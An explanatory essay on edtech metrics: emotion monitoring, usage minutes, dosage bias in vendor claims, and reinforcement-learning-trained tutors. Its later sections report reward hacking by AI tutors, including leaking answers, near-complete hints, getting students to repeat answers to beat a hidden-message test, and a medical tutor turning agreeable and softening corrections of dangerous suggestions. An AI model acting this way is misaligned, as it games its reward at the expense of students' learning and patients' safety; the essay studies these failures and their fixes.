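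Monitoring that tracks gaze or mouse movement can misclassify thinking as idleness. A student working out 1/3 + 1/4 on paper looks down and stops moving the mouse, just as she would if she were daydreaming. Rodrigo and colleagues point out that students in real classrooms often turn away from the screen to ask a teacher for help or help a classmate.

Even people find emotions hard to judge. Rodrigo and colleagues report that experts who coded students' emotions from laboratory videos agreed only modestly, at 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In Quezon City, two trained observers with teaching experience sat in the room with the students and reached 0.68. But in about 30 percent of the cases where at least one of them judged a student to be concentrating, the other judged her to be confused. A tutor would need to tell the two apart, because a confused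 student may need help and a concentrating one is better left alone. More accurate cameras won't solve this problem if developers train the software on labels that people disagree about.

Monitoring can change behavior. Vanacore and colleagues describe two studies in which students gamed the system less when the program showed them graphs of their own actions. The graphs may have made students reflect on how they worked, or reminded them that the program was monitoring them. Neither study measured learning, and students might learn to game the graphs too.

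The harm a false alarm does depends on what the system does in response. Scooter's detector made mistakes too, but a student who didn't need the extra exercises could answer them quickly and move on. It is much worse for a student to lose her break because she was looking at her notes. The European Union bans most uses of AI to infer emotions in schools.

### The punitive loop

Penalties could do the most damage if they make it harder for a student to meet the next target. Suppose Lena's school lets students go outside once they have finished the day's lessons. Lena makes more errors than her classmates, so she misses the target and works through the break. She gets tired and discouraged, makes even more errors, finishes even later, and starts the next day behind.

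How much extra work errors create depends on the mastery rule. If Lena must get ten answers in a row right, a drop in her accuracy from 90 to 80 percent more than doubles the average number of problems she needs. If she needs only three in a row, the same drop adds about one problem. A school with the stricter rule therefore risks a much stronger loop between errors and extra work.

The effect of fatigue is probably smaller than it sounds. Hans Henrik Sievertsen, Francesca Gino and Marco Piovesan (2016) studied about two million tests taken by Danish schoolchildren and found that scores fell by 0.9 percent of a standard deviation (SD) with each later hour of the day. At that rate, three extra hours would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Repeating fractions she doesn't understand may well tire Lena more than an ordinary school day, but the study didn't test that.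 Scores rose by 1.7 percent of an SD after a break of 20 to 30 minutes, so taking away a break is a poor way to improve answers.

Discouragement seems more likely to keep the loop going. In the ASSISTments study by Lim and colleagues, students who got an extra problem after an error were less likely to finish the assignment. Duolingo acknowledges that losing a streak can be demotivating and that the fear of losing one may stop people from starting. In its experiment with Streak Freezes, more people used the app each day when it forgave more missed days, which suggests that a softer penalty can increase practice. None of this evidence involves students who lost free time, though, and Duolingo's users can stop whenever they like.

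Baker describes laboratory studies in the United States and classroom studies in the Philippines in which students who became bored tended to stay bored. American students often relieve boredom by going off task, so software that penalizes every glance away from the screen could prolong their boredom, although these studies didn't test such software.

Extra work does not always make students feel worse. In Quezon City, observers recorded boredom 6.6 percent of the time with Scooter and 6.0 percent without, and frustration less than half a percent of the time in both groups. But those students saw the exercises as help, used the tutor for only 80 minutes, and didn't lose a break.

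None of these studies followed students through the whole loop, so we don't know how often it happens. A school could test it by randomly assigning some classes to end practice at a fixed time, whether or not students had met their targets, and then comparing errors, attendance and later test scores. The school could also just guarantee the break. Lena would finish fewer problems that day, but she could pick up where she left off the next morning.

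## Minutes, completions and other usage measures

Rewards and penalties for students depend on counts the software makes from its logs. Teachers, district offices and vendors use the same counts to judge whether a program is working. Producing these counts is part of learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about students' work.

The program adds up the timed events in each student's log, then combines the totals by class, school and district. A teacher can still look up a single lesson, but a district official may see only the average minutes per school.

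| Figure | What the program records | What people take it to mean | How it can rise without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Time between events, with some rule for pauses | Effort | Lena leaves a lesson open, or dawdles over easy problems |
| Log-ins | Each time she signs in | Steady habits | She signs in to save a streak and leaves |
| Lessons completed | She reached the end | Material covered | She clicks through hints or repeats old lessons |
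| Lessons passed | A quiz score above a cutoff, such as 70% | Material learned | She picks easy lessons or copies answers |
| Skills mastered | An estimate above the mastery cutoff | Lasting knowledge | She guesses or uses a shortcut, and later forgets |
| Engagement score | A weighted mix of the other counts | Interest and attention | Any of the above |

These figures can change independently. Minutes spent on Khan Academy don't directly affect a student's progress toward mastery, according to a reply on Khan Academy's support site. The student report for i-Ready, a widely used reading and mathematics program from Curriculum Associates, lists lessons completed and lessons passed side by side, so a teacher can spot a student who finishes ten and passes four. DreamBox's usage report combines sincere attempts and demonstrated understanding in one "Quality Lessons" column, though a teacher would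 probably want to see them separately.

Engagement scores are the hardest to interpret, because the vendor chooses what goes into them and how much each part counts. In a report, the American Psychological Association warns against treating students' engagement with an app as evidence that they are learning (Langreo, 2026, *Students’ Tech Engagement Doesn’t Equal Learning, Psychologists Warn*).

### What counts as a minute

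Vendors define minutes very differently, even though minutes look like the most objective of these figures. Age of Learning's *Using the Learner Activity Report to Track Usage Goals* describes two columns for the same student, one for all the time the program is open, including menus, idle time and a reward screen called the Dance Party, and one for time in learning activities only. Subject, an online course platform, treats any keystroke, click or scroll as active time. After 15 minutes without any of these, it asks whether the student is still there. According to Imagine Learning's *How usage time is calculated in Imagine Math PreK-2*, a child gets no credit for an exercise she leaves unfinished.

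Strict rules for counting minutes can miss real work. ScootPad, a practice program, gives the example of a student who was signed in for 25 minutes but whose teacher saw 1 minute 59 seconds, because the timer ran only while the exercise was in front of him. He had played a game for a couple of minutes and then opened a calculator in another tab. In *Learning Minutes in Activity Overview*, a post on Khan Academy's support site, an adult asks why a fifth-grader's 30 minutes by the timer became 12 in the report, and whether the program stops counting when he works on a whiteboard.

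Suppose Lena opens a lesson at 4:00 and answers problems at 4:02, 4:05, 4:25 and 4:27. She leaves the fifth problem on the screen and signs in again at 9:27, with no events in between. The analyst has to decide how much of the 20-minute and five-hour gaps to count as usage.

| Rule | Lena's time on task |
|---|---|
| Count every gap in full | 5 hours 27 minutes |
| Count no gap as more than 60 minutes | 87 minutes |
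| Count no gap as more than 30 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Count no gap as more than 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Replace gaps over 10 minutes with her average for shorter ones | 12 minutes |

If her weekly target is 30 minutes, she meets it under the first three rules and misses it under the last two. We can't tell from the log which rule is right, because she may have spent those 20 minutes working on paper or taking a break.

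In *Does Time-on-task Estimation Matter?*, Kovanović, Gašević and colleagues (2015) tested 15 such rules on logs from university courses. In a fully online course, they predicted final grades from the time students spent on five activities, such as reading discussions and viewing assignments. Time accounted for 6 percent of the variation in grades under the simplest rule and 28 percent under the most successful one. An analyst who tried every rule and published the best result could make time look about five times as informative as it does in the raw log.

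The choice of rule even changed the direction of a result. Under the simplest rule, students who spent more time viewing course resources got very slightly higher grades, other activities being equal, but under the rule that best predicted final grades, they got clearly lower ones. That rule was also the second worst of the 15 for one of the assignments, so no rule was best throughout.

In nine courses that combined online work with classes, the choice of rule mattered less, changing the explained variation by about 5 percentage points on average. Some of those predictions relied mainly on counts, such as uploaded assignments, which don't depend on the rule for pauses. A tutor also logs events more often than a university course site, so the gaps are shorter and easier to interpret. But the choice of cutoff remains a problem. Kovanović and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Baker found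 that 80 seconds was the best cutoff for detecting off-task behavior. Imagine Math waits 10 minutes before treating a child as idle, and Subject waits 15. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming*, which uses keystroke records from a programming course, suggests that such choices may explain why some studies contradict each other.

### The five-percent problem

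Vendors usually recommend a dosage, such as 30 minutes a week, and report gains for the students who reached it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) lists gains of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. The Khan Academy study covered 99 districts, but only 4.7 percent of students used the program for the recommended 30 minutes a week. Holt writes that the share was similarly low for the other products. If the other students in the Khan Academy study gained nothing, the average gain across all students was about 0.012 SD.

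The 5 percent figure is a rule of thumb and may not fit every program. Curriculum Associates reports an average of 34 minutes of active i-Ready lesson time per subject per week in kindergarten through fifth grade, with very few students above 50. If that average covers all students, many more than 5 percent must reach the recommended 30 minutes.

But i-Ready also recommends that students pass at least 70 percent of lesson quizzes. Curriculum Associates' *Impact of Time and Lesson Pass Rates on Student Learning Gains* (2021) compared students who met both recommendations with students who met neither, and found larger gains on the company's own test for the first group. Students who are learning well for any reason are more likely to pass quizzes, so this comparison would favor the first group even if i-Ready taught nothing. It also leaves out students who put in the recommended 30 minutes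 but failed most of the quizzes, the students a teacher would most want to know about.

Students who reach the dosage also differ from those who don't. Education Next describes a 2022 study of Zearn, another mathematics program, which found that the heaviest users in Washington, DC, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern. In the DreamBox study, differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. This still leaves a bias, because a teacher who reliably sets aside half an hour a week for a program may also be better organized in her other lessons.

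### How a useless product can appear to work

Suppose a district gives 1,000 students a program that teaches them nothing. With or without the program, 100 highly motivated students will gain 14 points on the state test this year, and the other 900 will gain 10. Motivated students are more likely to do what the school asks, so 40 of them reach the recommended dosage, compared with 10 of the others.

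| | Motivated students | Other students | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the dosage | 40 | 10 | 13.2 points |
| Did not reach it | 60 | 890 | 10.3 points |

The vendor can truthfully report that students who used the program as recommended gained 2.9 points more. If the standard deviation of the scores is 15 points, that is 0.20 SD, the same as the DreamBox result. Comparing students who started the year with equal scores might not help, because two students can have the same score in September and very different plans for the winter.

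The apparent benefit disappears when the district counts every student. The 1,000 students with the program gain 10.4 points on average, and so would 1,000 similar students without it. If the district responded to the vendor's report by making every student reach the dosage, the average gain would still be 10.4 points, or lower if the extra minutes replaced useful lessons.

### Two problems a week in Arizona

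The best recent illustration is a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, described in *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). The Deer Valley school district in Arizona gave Goblins to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and the tutor helped students solve them step by step through text, speech or drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland compared students who solved at least two problems a week with similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The first group scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardized test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

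The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference. The students who used it more may have been more motivated, as in the example above. Teachers also decided who used it. The district encouraged them to assign it to struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it, so part of the difference could come from the teachers. The study could also understate Goblins' effect if teachers gave the most problems to students who were about to fall behind. Dosage is measured by the number of problems solved, and students who are doing well will find it easier to solve more of them.

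Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, explains its approach in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). It paired vendors with independent researchers, and the vendors and districts agreed to the evaluations before they knew the results. That protects against a vendor hiding a bad result, but it can't remove differences between users and non-users. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomized trial, which could remove those differences.

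About half of the students reached two problems a week, which is impressive given the five-percent problem. Liu suspects that students liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher. But only 6 percent used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, the kind of dosage that other vendors recommend. Goblins compares its own figure of 55 percent with Khan Academy's 4.7 percent and claims about twelve times the reach. Goblins estimates that two problems take around five minutes, so the two percentages can't be compared, because one uses a five-minute standard and the other a thirty-minute one. At half an hour, the figures are 6 percent for Goblins and 4.7 percent for Khan Academy. A low dosage isn't misleading in itself, and if five minutes a week really helps, that is excellent news for schools.

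The claims became larger in advertising. Accelerate equated the 0.11 SD with about three extra months of learning. Goblins' *Achieve Two Years of Math Growth In A Single School Year* promises district leaders nearly two grade levels from 20 to 30 minutes a week. That figure may come from the company's own analysis, in which students who did ten problems a week grew 1.8 times as fast as the national average, but only 1.6 times as fast as classmates who didn't use the program. Those classmates must have grown about 1.1 times as fast as the national average without it. If "nearly two grade levels" refers to the same students, it includes more than a year of growth that they would probably have had anyway.

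### When minutes become a target

Low use embarrasses the officials who bought a program, so they will naturally ask schools for more minutes. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) notes that some states are spending millions of dollars on AI tutors that most children don't use for long enough to benefit. In one study it describes, the plan was for two 30-minute sessions a week, but students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

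Students can be graded or rewarded for meeting usage targets. Some teachers give full marks for the week to anyone who spends 30 minutes on i-Ready and passes one lesson. According to Happy Numbers' *Time and Task Targets*, students who reach their weekly time target get access to games. Happy Numbers' *Teacher Weekly Dashboard* explains that teachers can see how many students reached the target, which is 45 minutes by default from first grade up. Happy Numbers also sets a minimum number of tasks, which makes it harder to meet the goals by leaving the program open.

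A quota can also affect whom the teacher helps. Suppose Lena's school wants 80 percent of each class to reach 30 minutes a week. On Thursday, 14 of the 24 students in her class have done so, six are at 25 minutes, and four are at 4 minutes. The teacher needs six more students to meet the quota. The six at 25 minutes need only five more minutes each, or 30 minutes in total. Bringing the other four up to 30 minutes would take 104 minutes and still leave her two students short. So she sends the six to the computers and the class reaches 83 percent, but the four students who may need the most help get none.

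As Goodhart's law predicts, the quota also makes the minutes less informative. Once almost everyone has 30 minutes, the dashboard no longer distinguishes students who are practising from those waiting for the games to unlock.

The effect of quotas on learning is hard to separate from the effects of everything else a determined school does. The closest evidence is probably the Houston experiment, where paying students to master objectives raised the number they mastered far more than it raised their mathematics scores. A quota for minutes seems likely to improve learning even less, since mastering an objective at least requires right answers.

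Contracts can put similar pressure on vendors. Education Next reports that a Texas initiative gave grants only to districts with a plan for using a program as intended and a way to track that use. Holt also suggests that schools could pay vendors only for the time students spend using their software. That would stop districts from paying for software nobody opens, but the vendor would earn more by keeping students on the screen. If the contract counted all the time the program was open, the vendor could also earn more by making Dance Party longer.

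Raymond Pierce, president of the Southern Education Foundation, told Holt that it would be better still to pay only for growth in achievement. Holt expects that vendors would lose a lot of money, but he reports no results from a district that has tried it, and the outcome would depend heavily on how the contract defines growth. If the district with the useless program agreed to pay $50 for every student who gained at least 12 points, the vendor would collect $5,000 for the hundred motivated students, who would have gained 14 points without the program.

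A better contract would pay for the difference between students who were offered the program and similar students who weren't, whether or not they used it. In the example, the vendor would get nothing. But a vendor with a good program could reasonably object that it would also get nothing if the school never gave students time to use it. Counting only students who reach the dosage would answer that objection but bring back the original bias, because 40 of those 50 students were already motivated. The district could instead promise a fixed amount of class time and still count every student who was offered the program.

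### Why use is still worth tracking

Students have to use a program to benefit from it. Ken Koedinger, an education technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Holt that there is solid evidence that the amount of practice directly affects learning. In a feature on digital mathematics practice, Korbey (2025) reports that educators and experts think most students get too little practice, partly because teachers must cover more than two dozen standards in each grade.

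Interpreting a disappointing result also requires usage figures. In a randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* (2026) found that assigning students to Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD, and Khan Academy used this figure when it described the benefit over other software. The researchers, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, described engagement with Khanmigo as "thin", according to LA School Report. A district considering the program should expect a gain of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 SD unless it can get students to use it more.

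Low usage figures are generally more informative than high ones. If Lena has spent two minutes on the tutor this month, her teacher can tell without a test that it has almost certainly taught her nothing. If she has spent 120 minutes, the teacher still has to check what she can do on paper. More use isn't always better, either. Curriculum Associates' *Setting the Record Straight on i-Ready* says that school leaders track use partly to keep it within recommended limits.

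A low count may also be due to a fault in the program. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, told Holt about a class where few students watched the videos that explained difficult concepts. The program counted each video as a hint and deducted points for it, and a student who lost enough points might have to restart the problem set.

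## What tutors learn when they are trained on a reward

People wrote the rules for most of the tutors described so far, deciding, for example, that a video counts as a hint or that three right answers in a row mean mastery. Other tutors get their rules through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the actions that were rewarded more. The action may be the next exercise, a hint or a whole reply. The designers choose the reward, and the program often practices on simulated students. A training run can try tens of thousands of conversations in a day, while a product team can compare a few versions of a lesson in a month, so the training run finds easy ways to get a high score much faster.

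### Choosing exercises for a score

Suppose a tutor can give Lena easy or hard exercises. She gets the easy ones right 90 percent of the time and learns one unit from each. She gets the hard ones right 50 percent of the time and learns three units from each.

| Twenty exercises | Right answers | Units learned |
|---|---|---|
| All easy | 18 | 20 |
| All hard | 10 | 60 |

The tutor, rewarded with one point per right answer, starts by choosing exercises at random and soon averages about 0.9 points on easy ones and 0.5 on hard ones. It then picks the easy ones, and more data only confirms that choice. Lena learns a third of what she could have. The result would be similar if she learned only from exercises she got right, since a hard one would still teach her 1.5 units on average and an easy one 0.9.

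Planning further ahead is of limited help. What Lena learns from hard exercises could raise her later scores, but a tutor that also chooses the later exercises can keep choosing easy ones. The reward strongly favors preparing her for hard questions only if part of it depends on questions the tutor didn't choose, such as those on a test.

Designers can also pay more for harder questions. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses a reward of zero for a wrong answer and, for a right one, the difference between the exercise's difficulty and that of the easiest exercise available. The average reward for an exercise is then

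(a − a_min) × P(right)

where a is its difficulty and a_min is the lowest difficulty in the collection. If easy exercises in Lena's example earned one point and hard ones three, the averages would be 0.9 and 1.5, and the tutor would choose the hard ones.

This is a clear improvement, but the reward still contains no measure of learning, as the paper acknowledges. Oddly, the difficulty that earns the highest reward also depends on the easiest exercise available. The paper assumes that the chance of a right answer follows a standard S-shaped curve and depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. If the easiest exercise is three units below Lena's level on that scale, the reward is highest for exercises she gets right about 61 percent of the time. If it is only one unit below, that figure falls to about 36 percent. Deleting some very easy exercises that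 Lena would never have seen could therefore lead the tutor to give her much harder ones.

### Rewards that come from a model

Other researchers try to reward knowledge itself, which they have to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) rewards the tutor for increases in a knowledge-tracing model's estimate of what the student knows. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) uses the share of all the questions in a dataset that the student can answer at each step. A tutor can't raise this share just by choosing easy exercises, as it could if the reward counted right answers to the exercises it chose.

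But any error in the model becomes an error in the reward. In the first of these papers, the model also plays the student during training, so the tutor never meets anyone who learns differently from the model's predictions. The paper uses a neural model, but the older BKT shows the problem more simply. BKT already allows for how often Lena will answer right or wrong, so on average her answers don't change its estimate. The only rise it expects comes from the assumed chance of learning, T:

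expected rise = (1 − p) × T

After Lena makes a long run of errors in adding fractions, the model's estimate p for her is about 0.11. With T at 0.1, the model predicts that each further problem will raise p by about 0.09, compared with 0.02 on a skill where p is 0.8. A tutor trained on this simulated Lena would tend to send the real Lena back to fractions, where she is learning nothing. Training on her actual answers could correct this, because p would not rise, but she would have to do the useless problems first.

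Mastery learning implicitly rewards a tutor in the same way, giving it one point each time the estimated probability that a student knows a skill passes 0.95. A tutor rewarded for each skill the student actually knew might behave quite differently.

A simulation can also leave out something the tutor needs to learn about, such as forgetting. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a program that could teach, quiz or review, using a simulated student who never forgot anything. The program lost one point per step, gained one for each right quiz answer and received 500 when the student had mastered everything. It learned to finish in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed rotation of the three actions. Quizzes rose from a third of its actions to between 36 and 39 percent.

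Hallmark attributes the lean toward quizzes to the points for right answers. The lean is slight, though, and the 500-point bonus probably mattered more. The absence of forgetting is a bigger problem, because reviewing old material to aid memory could never increase the reward, however long the training lasted.

### Experiments with real learners

Researchers have used methods like these to order exercises since the 1960s. By the end of 2018, they had tested such methods on real learners in about 40 controlled experiments. In a little over half of the experiments, at least one trained tutor did significantly better than every baseline, usually on a final test or in time to mastery. Ten showed no significant difference. In one, the trained tutor did worse than a method that used a more sophisticated model of memory but hadn't been fitted to data.

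How well trained tutors worked depended heavily on the task. For flashcard-style learning, such as foreign vocabulary, they outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. Each word can be learned more or less separately, and psychologists had good models of how people forget words. For connected topics, such as those in school mathematics, no experiment showed a clear benefit. Many of the successful tutors were also tested only against weak alternatives. About 70 percent of the experiments that found a benefit compared the trained tutor only with a random order or with other trained tutors that had no record of success. About 35 percent of the experiments that found no benefit relied on such comparisons.

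One of the best early results came from a reward tied to lasting memory. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a model of German vocabulary learning that distinguished words a student knew temporarily from words learned permanently. Only permanently learned words counted, and he checked the result with a delayed test. Compared with students who saw the words in random order, students taught this way did 108 percent better, and students who chose their own words did 53 percent better.

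Two other projects chose rewards that were easier to collect, and their results don't show whether students learned more. In 2000, Joseph Beck and two colleagues trained a tutor to reduce the time students spent on each problem. It did, but a tutor can achieve that by teaching well or by choosing quick problems. In 2014, Travis Mandel and colleagues trained a program to increase the number of levels players completed in an educational game, and it beat a sequence designed by experts.

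A quiz at the end of a lesson can tie the reward more closely to learning. The program in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) chose among four kinds of support for children and updated its reward both during the activity and after a final quiz. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that its scheduler compared favorably with two simpler ones when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout are considered together. Those outcomes make sense for an online course, but a school would want to see the learning gains separately, since fewer assignments and lower dropout could offset weaker learning in a combined judgment.

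### A tutor trained on engagement

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the reward was based on how a conversation looked. The researchers worked with Futurewhiz, whose chatbot tutors Dutch high-school students in 13 subjects. They trained a small program, called a router, to choose one of 20 sets of instructions for the chatbot at the start of each conversation. For example, one set tells the chatbot to coach the student step by step with plenty of praise, and another tells it to have the student explain the topic.

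After each conversation, a language model answered 14 yes-or-no questions about the transcript, and the reward was a weighted sum of the answers. To set the weights, the researchers had experts rate 138 conversations and measured how strongly each feature correlated with the ratings. These are some of the results:

| Feature of the conversation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Student corrects or reflects on a mistake | 0.436 |
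| Student's answers are mostly right | 0.387 |
| Student answers at least two questions | 0.368 |
| Tutor adjusts its help step by step | 0.341 |
| Student sends at least four substantial messages | 0.315 |
| Student shows understanding | 0.150 |
| Student asks at least two questions on the topic | −0.016 |
| Student shows curiosity | −0.161 |

A student who answers two questions and sends four messages adds 0.683 to the score, more than four times as much as a student who shows understanding. Asking a "why" question that goes beyond the task lowers the score. The negative weight for curiosity may be due to chance in a sample of 138, but it was still part of the router's reward. The score also counts some behavior twice, since a student who answers several questions has usually sent several messages.

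In simulations, the router scored 0.694 on this measure, compared with 0.647 and 0.640 for two fixed sets of instructions. The researchers then randomly assigned 359 real students to the router or to Futurewhiz's usual instructions, and the advantage disappeared. Over 656 conversations in March and April 2026, the router averaged 0.565 and the usual instructions averaged 0.569.

The researchers also counted how often students went on to do exercises the same day. The rate was 19.6 percent with the usual instructions and 19.1 percent when the router chose the instructions it rated highest. When the router chose more randomly, as it did about a fifth of the time, the rate was 28.1 percent. That group was small, and the overall difference between the router and the usual instructions could easily be due to chance.

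Chang and colleagues didn't test students' knowledge before and after, so the trial can't show whether anyone learned more. The closest measure, accuracy on the exercises, was 75.3 percent when the router chose its top-ranked instructions, 71.4 percent with the usual instructions and 64.3 percent when the router chose more randomly. None of these differences was statistically significant. Accuracy was measured only for students who went on to the exercises, so a tutor that persuaded more weak students to practice could lower the average even if it helped them.

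Conversations that led to exercises had slightly higher scores (0.599 compared with 0.560), which the researchers take as support for their measure. But Futurewhiz instructs the chatbot to offer a practice button once the student seems to understand the topic, so conversations that go well would lead to exercises more often partly because of that instruction.

During the trial, the router moved away from asking students to explain the topic and toward coaching with praise. Students who have to explain something themselves probably make more mistakes and give up sooner, and both would lower the score. But practice that causes more errors often teaches more, as Soderstrom and Bjork found, so training on the reward may have moved the router away from the better method. Coaching may instead have been the right choice for tired teenagers, and the trial has no data that could settle which explanation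 is correct.

### When telling the answer pays

Choosing among 20 sets of instructions leaves the language model itself unchanged. Other researchers train the model, so that the reward affects every sentence it writes. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model this way, in a system now known as TutorRL. A second language model played the student and sometimes failed at the mathematics problems it was given. After the two models discussed a problem, the student tried it several times with the whole conversation still in view. The share of right answers was the main part of the reward.

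The easiest way to raise that share is to state the answer, because the student can then copy it. Researchers call this answer leakage, and it is also a common fault in ordinary chatbots, which are trained to answer questions. This model gave away the solution in 29.3 percent of conversations before training and in 89.5 percent after training on the student's success alone.

To prevent this, the researchers had other language models judge each conversation and subtracted a penalty, λ, if any judge found that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful:

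reward = share of right answers − λ (if a judge rejects the conversation)

Suppose Lena always answers correctly when the tutor tells her the answer, and 60 percent of the time when it gives good hints. Telling earns a reward of 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty for telling, and hinting earns an average of 0.6, so hinting is the better choice if the penalty is above 0.4. On a harder problem, where hints work only 20 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.8. With a penalty of 0.75, the tutor would earn more reward by giving hints on the first problem and telling her the answer to the second, which is the one she most needs to learn to solve.

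The researchers tried several penalties. The middle column shows how many percentage points the student's success rate rose from before the conversation to after it.

| Penalty | Rise in success | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
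| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Larger penalties generally reduced both leakage and success, though not smoothly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. This description may overstate what a school gives up by choosing a high penalty, since much of the 36-point rise presumably came from copying. The test can't separate copying from learning, because the student can always see the conversation.

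Models trained with low penalties also learned to give most of the answer without stating it. One reduced the remaining work to a question like "2+3=?". The student supplies the last number, so the transcript looks a little more like teaching.

The measured rate of leakage also depends on how it is judged. In a later comparison by a different team, which shared two researchers with the first, a TutorRL model gave away the solution in 83 percent of conversations, compared with 93 percent for the model it was built from. The later team used a different judge and probably stricter rules, so a figure such as 5.4 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how leakage was defined.

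### Corrections that became too polite

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor to guide groups of medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. In early experiments, one reward depended on whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis before the students had examined the evidence.

Another reward favored a friendly tone. The tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction when a student suggested something dangerous. This would be like calling Lena's 2/7 a great start and moving on. The harm is much greater when the error concerns a patient's treatment.

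The researchers replaced these rewards with separate scores for the structure of the reply, the analysis of each student, and medical accuracy and safety. Any critical failure now triggered a 15-point penalty, whatever the other scores were. Early in training, 8 to 12 percent of the tutor's replies triggered it, and later fewer than 2 percent did.

When He and colleagues trained a version without this automatic penalty, its score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases, while its score for teaching strategy barely changed (8.33 to 8.30). A reward that adds up good qualities can evidently let good teaching make up for unsafe advice. But the scores came from another language model, and the researchers don't report how often the tutor revealed a diagnosis or softened a correction under the early rewards. In a separate study, 200 medical students rated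 the finished tutor highly, but the researchers say longer trials are needed to measure lasting learning.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) change the test that produces the reward. Their training method, EDUARDO, again uses a language model as the student, and it tries to reward the tutor only for what the student can do without the tutor's help.

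First, the researchers pair each problem with a variant that has different numbers or a different story but is solved the same way. In one pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1, which is 8. In the variant, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Both become easy once the student sees that the equation gives the value of the first two terms. A student who has only memorized the 8 cannot solve the variant. The researchers made 8,671 such pairs.

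Before tutoring, the student tries the variant 16 times to measure the starting success rate. The tutor and the student then discuss the original problem, with at most 11 messages from the tutor. The tutor doesn't get the solution, so it has to work it out.

For the test, the program replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's own. The student then tries the variant another 16 times with only this record to look at. This is like an exam in which Lena may use the notes she wrote herself but not the teacher's handout. Her notes are useless if the tutor explained everything and she replied "ok, thanks", but they might help her add 2/5 and 1/3 if she wrote that 1/3 is 4/12 and 1/4 is 3/12.

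The reward is based on the normalized gain, which is the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

If the student solves the variant 40 percent of the time before the conversation and 55 percent after it, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25. A rise from 80 to 85 percent also gives 0.25, so the reward does not favor students with more room to improve. If the student does worse afterwards, the gain is the difference between the two rates, so a fall from 40 to 30 percent counts as −0.10. The program also reduces positive gains when the tutor writes or reasons at great length.

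Finally, a judge that is also a language model applies two checks, or "gates", to each conversation. The tutor must tell the student only correct things and address every mistake the student makes to pass the first gate. It must not give away the solution to pass the second. If the conversation fails either gate, the tutor gets a reward of −0.2 regardless of the student's gain.

Under the rule on handing over solutions, the tutor fails if it gives the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. This applies even when the tutor phrases a hint as a question. If it opened by asking Lena what 1/3 and 1/4 are in twelfths, it would fail, because the question contains the key step. Once she has tried and got 2/7, it may tell her to look for a common denominator.

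### The same gain with twice the telling

The researchers tested whether a new problem and hidden messages are enough to stop a tutor from giving answers away. They trained the smallest, 4-billion-parameter version of the tutor four times, once with the full method and once without each of its three main parts. They then tested each version on 494 new problems.

| Version | Average gain | Conversations with a handed-over solution |
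|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Tutor's messages left visible | 0.24 | 13% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often, but the student's gain was almost the same, with differences well within the margin of error. Macina and colleagues conclude that the simulated student improves by about the same amount whether it works out the solution or copies it. Handing over solutions no longer increased the tutor's reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training did not discourage it.

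If the student copies a solution into its own messages, hiding the tutor's words doesn't remove it. During development, the researchers saw tutors exploit this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. They also saw tutors send empty remarks and get rewarded for gains the student made unaided. The finished method penalizes both behaviors through the first gate, which fails a tutor that dictates what the student should write or never engages with the problem.

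Leakage was lowest in the last row of the table, for the version that didn't hide the tutor's words. But that version often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space, and 27 percent of its messages reached the student empty and so couldn't give anything away. Its low leakage therefore doesn't show that hiding the tutor's words is harmful.

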